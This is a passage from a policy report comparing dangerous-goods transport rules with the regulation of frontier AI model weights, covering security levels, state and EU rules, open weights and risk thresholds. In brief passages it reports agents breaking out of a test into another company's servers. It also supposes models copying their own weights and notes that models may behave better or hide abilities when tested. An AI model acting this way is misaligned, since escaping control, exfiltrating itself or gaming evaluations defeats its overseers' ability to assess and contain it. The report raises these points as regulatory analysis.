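The scale gives people a common vocabulary. A regulator that asks for level 3 security at least specifies the type of attacker to defend against, whereas developers may interpret "appropriate" security in different ways. The scale also lets the protection match the danger of the model, as graded packages do for radioactive material.

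But a security level is much harder to verify than a package, because an attacker, unlike a fire, looks for the weakest point. Friendly hackers can show that a system falls short of level 4 by breaking into it, but if they fail, a foreign intelligence service with more people and time might still succeed. Two regulators could therefore agree that a model needs level 4 but disagree about whether a particular data centre provides it.

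The scale also assumes human attackers. Since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's servers, developers have had to consider that a model might try to copy its own weights or help an outsider copy them. The model would already be inside the defences, with some of a trusted employee's access and possibly the skills of a very good hacker.

Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would take years and help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since worked on what the level would require in practice, including isolated networks, trustworthy hardware and staff vetting. Developers have to make some of these decisions early, because they can't easily move a data centre, or replace all their chips if they come to doubt a supplier. No frontier developer seems to have shown publicly that it has reached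 level 5.

Strict isolation of model weights also makes it harder for researchers to experiment with a model and for customers to use it. A developer that protects its weights much better than its competitors may therefore fall behind them, which is an argument for a common minimum standard.

### What the Code, the states and the companies require

The EU Code of Practice has the most detailed requirements. A signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. It must then either adopt the code's safeguards or show that other measures achieve the same goal. The safeguards include keeping a register of every place where the weights are stored and encrypting the weights in storage and in transit. An earlier draft used RAND's security level 3 as a minimum, but the final text has no numbered level.

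California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. New York and Illinois copied this requirement. None of the three laws specifies which attackers the protections must withstand or sets a minimum level of security, so a developer could in principle comply with that part of the law by accurately describing weak security.

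| | EU Code of Practice | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the strength of protection | The developer, but the AI Office can question it | The developer |
| Attackers it must consider | Outsiders not working for a state, insiders and others it expects | None named |
| Closed model weaker than the best open one | Exempt from the security commitment | No special exemption |
| Report of stolen weights | Within five days | Only if the theft leads to death or injury, unless another part of the definition applies |

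The Code has the same exemption for weaker models as the American export control had, and for the same reason. The release of a new open model could therefore exempt several closed ones from the security commitment in Europe too.

The last row shows a serious weakness in the state laws. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer might not have to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt. By then, the thief could have made many copies. An early report would at least let governments prepare for misuse of the model.

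Companies' own frameworks are sometimes more specific than these laws. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended security levels aligned with RAND's, from level 2 for models that could help with biological or chemical weapons to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers, but not the most sophisticated state operations. OpenAI's 2025 framework tied security to its own "High" and "Critical" capability levels, without using RAND's scale.

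Two companies might protect equally dangerous models to different standards, and a thief would only need to steal from the less secure one. A regulator would struggle to tell which company that was, because the companies' frameworks describe security in different terms and companies have good reasons to keep the details secret.

### The argument over open weights

Security measures and export licences matter only while a developer keeps its weights closed. Some developers publish their weights, and people disagree strongly about whether they should be allowed to publish those of the most capable models.

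The main argument against publishing model weights is that nobody can undo it. A 2024 report by NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, explained that the developer loses control over users and can no longer see what they do. A website can delete the file, but people who have already downloaded it can go on sharing it. The French company Mistral AI released one model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to each other, so there was no central copy to remove.

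Publishing the weights also weakens the safeguards inside the model. A company that offers a chatbot can filter questions, ban abusive users and fix a weakness quickly, but someone who holds the weights can switch off the filters and retrain the model to answer questions it used to refuse. The evaluation before an open release therefore has to measure what the model can do without its safeguards.

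The case for openness is also strong, and the Bureau of Industry and Security emphasised it when restricting closed models. Small research groups can study the safety of an open model and develop defences against attacks without a company's permission. Governments can test it independently, and the first two joint exercises of the AI safety institutes used downloadable models. Small companies can use it to build products that large developers have not thought of or lack the expertise to make, such as many of the best translation tools.

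Open weights also limit the power of a few large companies. If only three firms hold the best models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for which purposes. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers does not have to send patient records to a supplier or worry that the supplier will withdraw the model.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a new open model adds to what people can already get. Publishing another model does little harm if a malicious user can find the same instructions in a library or in last year's open model. But if the new model is the first that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, publishing it could do enormous harm, and the benefits to translation companies would not make up for it. Supporters and opponents of openness could agree on this principle and still disagree about a particular model, because the evaluations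 are uncertain.

As a compromise, a developer could first offer a model through an API, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights some months later. This works fairly well against hacking, since software makers can use the delay to find and fix the weaknesses that the model exposes. It helps much less with biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment take far longer to develop and distribute than software updates.

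If the United States alone prohibited publishing the weights of models above some level of danger, the restriction would mainly remove American companies from the market for open models, since Americans could still download foreign ones. An international limit would solve this problem only if every country with a capable developer joined.

In 2024, NTIA recommended that the federal government monitor open models, compare the evidence with set thresholds and act if the risks became significant enough. According to the trade publication Forkast, the government's newer framework for reviewing frontier models covers closed models and does not restrict open ones after release. Forkast objects that any dangerous ability is already in the weights by then. Monitoring open models can still help a government prepare its defences, but if it waits until one crosses the threshold, it can restrict only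 later models.

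## What the cases share, and whether the dangerous-goods approach fits frontier AI

The table compares all the cases, counting unfinished delays up to 1 October 2026.

| Case | Who writes the rule | How it becomes law | Measured lag | What happens meanwhile | What recognition rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goods | UN experts, then ICAO for air and the IMO for sea | A US agency cites a dated edition | 16 months for the last finished US air update, 21 months so far for the next | US regulators tolerate the newer edition | The shipper's classification under shared tests |
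| Lithium-ion ban on passenger aircraft | ICAO | A US agency amends its rules | 35 months | Most airlines comply by choice | The shipper's declaration |
| Radioactive packages | IAEA | Two US agencies amend their rules | 69 months so far, from the date in the air rules | Companies use the newer air and sea codes | A certificate based on tests with fixed figures |
| Aircraft | ICAO sets minimum standards, the FAA and EASA add detail | National or EU law | Not measured | Each country can file differences | Confidence in the home authority's findings |
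| Medicine factories | The EU and the US separately | An agreement between them | No common rule, but 21 years to recognise every EU inspectorate | Both sides inspect the same factories | Audits of the inspectorates |
| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers and European standards bodies | It applies directly | No international rule to adopt | High-risk duties wait 12 to 16 months, and a code covers general-purpose models | No agreement with a non-EU country yet |
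| US state laws | California, then New York and Illinois | State statutes | No international rule to adopt | Voluntary federal arrangements | Federal reporting rules, none designated yet |
| AI institutes | The institutes develop test methods | They don't become law | Nothing to measure | Developers volunteer models for testing | Joint tests, without formal acceptance |
| Model weights | The US wrote a control and later deleted it | A US regulation | Nothing to measure | Developers choose most of their own security | Nothing yet |

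In the older cases, experts usually agree on an international text and the United States copies it late. The delay harms trade less than it otherwise would because regulators let companies use the newer text in the meantime. It is also avoidable. Canada adopts new editions of the radioactive-package rules automatically, Britain applied the latest sea code on time, and the United States itself was on time in 2007 and 2013.

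Regulators rely on each other's findings more easily when those findings can be expressed in figures, as with a cask, than when they depend on many judgements, as with an aircraft. Medicines are a partial exception, because the FDA relies on European inspectors' judgement after spending years auditing their inspectorates.

Some jurisdictions have laws on frontier AI, but there is no international text for them to copy, so the dangerous-goods approach would have to start with a common way to describe how dangerous a model is.

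### Applying chemical rules to AI

Nobody seems to have published a direct proposal to regulate model weights as hazardous cargo. The closest is a thought experiment in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (Dodds, 2020), which concerns registering chemicals rather than transporting them. Under the EU's chemicals law, REACH, a company must register a potentially hazardous substance and provide safety data before making or importing it in large amounts. Companies that register the same substance share test results and costs, partly to avoid repeating animal tests. American law has a similar system, in which a company that paid for a test can charge others to use the data.

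Dodds suggested similar duties for well-defined uses of AI, such as facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. Companies would register their systems, test them by agreed methods and share some of the data and costs. Dodds acknowledged that this would work best for uses with similar data requirements, and that governments might prefer to ban some uses.

Sharing test results would be harder for frontier models than for a chemical that several factories make, because each developer trains a different model and a test of one is weak evidence about another. Developers could still share the cost of designing the test. Companies that build on the same open model could also share some results, because they start with identical weights.

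Registration determines which products a company may sell, while transport rules set out how it must label, protect and move them. Each main part of the transport system has a rough counterpart in AI.

The counterpart of a hazard class is a capability threshold for a particular danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model, like a chemical, can have more than one hazard. AI has no equivalent of the UN number, though *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, proposes a standard identifier for AI safety hazards to complement those that exist for security problems. Governments do not even have a common name for the models they want to regulate. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that "dual-use foundation models", the term in a 2023 American executive order, is not synonymous with the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic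 risk".

RAND's security levels grade how well a model is protected rather than how dangerous it is, so they are not equivalent to packing groups, which grade the danger of a package's contents. Regulators would need a rule that sets the security level for each model according to its danger, much as the X, Y or Z code on a package shows which packing groups it may hold. *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI* describes how American biosafety guidance already matches the strictness of a laboratory's precautions to the organism it handles, and suggests doing the same for models.

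The packaging test corresponds to a test of a model's safeguards. A developer would have to test both the security that keeps thieves away from the weights and the filters that stop customers from using the model for harm.

The shipping paper corresponds to model documentation. NIST is drafting a standard on documenting AI models and datasets and plans to submit it to the American committee that takes part in ISO and IEC work on AI. The committee would then have to propose it internationally, and other countries could change or reject it.

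The competent authority would be an AI institute or regulator. It would probably have to check more than chemicals authorities do, because developers have a commercial interest in the result and a lot of freedom in how they test.

### A shipping paper for one model

Suppose a Californian developer wants to send a closed model to a data centre in Norway so that it can respond to European customers faster. The model is good at breaking into computer networks, and the developer has agreed to follow an AI version of the dangerous-goods rules. All the details below are invented.

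| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Model M, version 3.2, 1.05 terabytes, with a hash of the weights |
| Accompanying software | Filters, version 3.2.1, with a separate hash |
| Kind of danger | Cyberattacks |
| Degree of danger | Broke into 14 of 20 simulated company networks, where the threshold is 10 |
| Test conditions | UK institute, August 2026, filters off, web browser and command line allowed, 50 attempts per network |
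| Protection required | Security level 4 |
| Copies | One in storage and no more than 12 running |
| Permitted use | Answering customers' questions, with no further training and no transfer to another site |
| Sender and recipient | Names, addresses and a responsible person at each company |
| Approvals | American certificate number, Norwegian validation and any conditions |
| Valid until | 28 February 2027, or earlier if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools |
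| Emergency response | A telephone number answered at all hours, and instructions for disconnecting the model and withdrawing its decryption keys |
| Declaration | A signed statement that the entries are correct |

Emergency instructions should be specific. In its pending update, PHMSA proposes that the information travelling with large battery containers identify the main type of battery and give the immediate steps for handling a fire. A data centre employee who sees a model attacking another company's server would need equally practical instructions.

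The developer would send the paper to the two national authorities and the data centre before transferring the encrypted file. The data centre would compute the hash of the file it received and compare it with the hash on the paper. A match would confirm that it had the model the institute tested. When the contract ended, the data centre would delete its copies and confirm the deletion in writing.

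Norway was not among the founding members of the institute network, so its authority might have to rely on the British test. The paper would help the authority decide whether to do so, because it records what the testers allowed the model to use and how much effort they put into the test.

The paper for a file of model weights would have to stay confidential, because a public label would mainly help thieves decide what to steal. The diamond-shaped hazard label on a drum is public because a passing firefighter may need it. The paper would be more like the certificate for a radioactive package, which goes to the authorities along the route.

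### Can a regulator classify something that keeps changing?

An oven test on charcoal should give much the same result in any properly equipped laboratory, but a model's test result depends on its tools, its prompts, the number of attempts and any further training. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and remain undetected. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

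But chemical classifications are less fixed than this comparison suggests. Under PHMSA's proposal, the classification of a hot ammonium nitrate solution would depend on its concentration, water content, acidity, temperature and amounts of chlorine and combustible material. New evidence can also change a classification, as it did for tetramethylammonium hydroxide, and new battery chemistries such as sodium-ion need new entries. Developers could likewise classify a model again after modifying it.

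This would work for changes that the developer makes, but the developer may not know that a customer has connected the model to new software or that somebody has published a prompt that gets around its safeguards. By contrast, publishing an idea online can't change the concentration of ammonium nitrate in a tank. A model's classification should therefore expire after a few months, even if its weights haven't changed.

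Retesting would also not solve the problem of a model that hides its abilities, because a regulator could repeat the same flawed test every month and get the same reassuring result. The regulator would need different testers, some with access to the model's internal workings. Even then, it would have less reason for confidence than an engineer who has watched a fire test on a cask.

### Copies, thieves and published models

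Customers eventually use up most dangerous goods, and until then regulators can require carriers to track the most dangerous ones. *FMCSA seeks renewal of hazardous materials shipment tracking requirements* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that companies carrying certain hazardous materials by road in the United States must keep shipment tracking and communication records, and that the road haulage regulator wanted to renew this requirement in November 2026.

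Copies of weights are much harder to follow. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares published weights to encryption software rather than to the centrifuges used to enrich uranium, and argues that governments should pay more attention to hardware, which they can physically check. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, had similarly proposed that the government track data centres capable of efficiently producing frontier models, set minimum cybersecurity standards for them and establish where each model came from.

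Tracking data centres would detect the training of a new model more easily than the use of a stolen one, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it and could be done in a small data centre that might not be on the register.

The dangerous-goods system also focuses more on accidents than on theft, but theft may be the more serious problem for frontier AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, argues that obtaining a model's weights is functionally equivalent to having trained it. A foreign state could therefore steal a model for far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars the developer spent on it.

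Rules for the most dangerous cargo do cover security. American companies need written security plans to transport certain hazardous materials, and shipments of used reactor fuel require planned routes and armed escorts. A system for weights could also require stronger security for more dangerous models. But escorts can leave once the fuel reaches a secure site, whereas the risk to weights may be greatest after they arrive, when the data centre decrypts them to run the model. An AI version would have to concentrate on security at the destination for as long as the weights are there.

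The dangerous-goods approach would do little once a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can give a shipping paper to everyone who downloads a file. An American rule that prevented publication would also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Yet they describe restrictions on releasing open models as prior restraint, a limit on speech before publication that American courts rarely accept. A rule about private transfers between companies seems legally safer.

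### Regulating the company as well as the cargo

Even with a perfect test, focusing on individual models may be a mistake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that frontier AI changes too fast for "the AI model" to be a good basis for regulation, and suggests regulating frontier companies and all their models instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also published a proposal to regulate large developers, though not as the only form of AI regulation.

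A company-wide rule could cover research practices, internal use and security that protects several models at once. It would also avoid some arguments about whether a modified model counts as a new one. But a rule based on the developer's size might not cover a small company that has a dangerous model, perhaps because a larger company sent it the weights.

The dangerous-goods system regulates both companies and individual shipments. Companies must train their staff and, in some cases, register with the government, and each shipment must have correct paperwork. Frontier AI rules could similarly put general duties on developers and additional ones on anyone who receives especially dangerous weights. The American state laws handle the general duties on developers reasonably well, but they put no matching duties on a data centre that only stores or runs another company's model.

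### A two-year cycle and a four-month doubling time

The UN's two-year cycle plus the 16-month lag of the latest completed US air rule update (PHMSA, 2024) comes to 40 months. That total excludes much of the time experts spend discussing a proposal before it enters an edition.

METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are somewhat longer than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, and Anthropic gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*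 (June 2026).

If the doubling time stayed constant, task length would grow by this factor:

growth = 2^(elapsed time ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Growth in 24 months | Growth in 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 13 times | 74 times |
| 4 months | 64 times | About 1,000 times |
| 89 days | About 300 times | About 13,000 times |

These numbers are not forecasts. METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A thousandfold increase from 16 hours would be 16,000 hours, about eight years of full-time work, and nobody has a test for that. A correction in March 2026 reduced METR's figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. The tasks are mostly about software, so they are weak evidence about biology. A model that can complete tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice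 as dangerous.

But even the slowest estimate leaves a large gap between the rules and the technology. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and international researchers, reaches a similar conclusion without using task lengths. It contrasts international negotiations that take years with AI systems that change monthly or even weekly.

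Some rules would go out of date faster than others. A requirement to record every copy of the weights could remain useful for decades, while a numerical threshold might last only a year or two. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) gives the example of a rule that covers only models costing at least $100 million to train. As hardware gets cheaper, a developer can train an equally powerful model for less and escape the rule. A sensible approach would put the lasting duties in a treaty or statute and the thresholds in an annex that experts can change quickly.

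International bodies can act quickly when they have to. ICAO's ban on lithium-ion cargo took effect 39 days after the ICAO Council adopted it, less than half the shortest doubling time in the table. But the ban followed years of fire tests and two years of meetings. An AI body with the same emergency power would still need to have evidence ready before it had to act.

### How much risk is acceptable?

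Somebody has to decide where to set a common capability threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest deriving it from a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. They cite an American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

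For AI, regulators would first decide how much added risk they could accept. Researchers would then estimate how a model's capabilities might lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the point where the risk became too high without further safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommend using training compute only as an initial filter, because it is easy to measure but a poor indicator of risk.

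A simple invented example shows how hard the middle step is. Suppose two groups a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, and each would have a 0.1 percent chance of success without it. Regulators decide that the model may add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack each year. To a close approximation:

added risk = number of attempts × (chance with the model − chance without it)

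0.0001 = 2 × (chance with the model − 0.001)

The model could therefore raise each group's chance of success to at most 0.105 percent. An experiment would need more than six million participants in each of two groups to detect such a small difference reliably, even if researchers could safely ask people to make biological weapons. In practice, researchers would have to test the model on individual steps, such as correcting a mistake in a laboratory procedure, and use expert judgement to estimate the rest.

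Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risk estimates are highly unreliable, and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They also warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Boeing's calculation for MCAS shows how a disputed assumption can help a design meet a numerical limit. But without a risk threshold, a company can set its capability threshold wherever is convenient and never explain how much risk it has accepted.

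*AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations that the European think tank CFG issued before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, called on governments to agree on interim international thresholds immediately. These would combine training compute with abilities such as helping to make biological agents, self-replication and improving the model's own code. Governments would begin with qualitative descriptions and replace them with numbers as the evidence improved. According to CFG, experts in radiology and food safety have also set interim limits when they had little experimental data.

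The summit produced a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but no common risk thresholds seem to have followed. CFG's plan still lets governments start without settling every scientific question. Its weakness is that regulators may agree on a vague threshold and then interpret it differently.

### Which devices could frontier AI borrow?

In its report, the World Internet Conference draws lessons from aviation, shipping and nuclear safety but warns against simply replicating their institutions, because AI is more autonomous, changes more and affects more fields. Governments could borrow individual mechanisms without copying the whole system.

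Graded approval looks like the most useful feature for frontier AI. An early version for AI by the Future of Life Institute (2023) would have required registration in the developer's country and safety audits by national authorities in every country where people could use the model, even for models that could do only minor harm. For a popular chatbot, this could mean more than a hundred audits. The rules for radioactive packages divide the work better, since one country can approve many designs alone and only the most dangerous need approval from several. CFG's recommendations would similarly let a model enter other markets without further procedures once one country with adequate laws had declared it low-risk. For a transfer of dangerous weights, approval from the sending and receiving countries might be enough.

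Provisional entries also fit a fast-moving technology. Just as the UN experts borrowed lithium-ion rules for sodium-ion batteries, regulators could apply their existing cybersecurity rules to a new kind of AI agent until they had better tests. They could also issue approvals that expire. *PHMSA Issues ‘International Harmonization’ Rule* (Luczak) describes an American dangerous-goods rule that authorised road and rail transport under a temporary certificate as part of closer alignment with Canada. A provisional entry works less well for an ability that doesn't closely resemble anything already regulated, because regulators then have no rules to borrow.

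Interim acceptance of newer editions would be easy to adopt but might achieve less for AI than it does for chemicals. Airlines want to follow the newest air rules because other countries require them, so PHMSA only has to promise not to penalise airlines for doing so. If a newer AI test is stricter and no large market requires it, developers have little reason to use it early. The AI Office or a state regulator could at least say it won't penalise developers for replacing an outdated test with a better one.

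Tacit acceptance could speed up changes to thresholds, but governments would first need a treaty, and the United States rejects global control of AI. Governments would also have to decide who could block an amendment. Under the shipping treaty, countries with half of the world's merchant tonnage can block one. If an AI treaty used shares of computing power instead of tonnage, the United States might be able to block amendments alone. A treaty that counted only countries could let a majority with no frontier developers impose rules on the few governments that have to enforce them.
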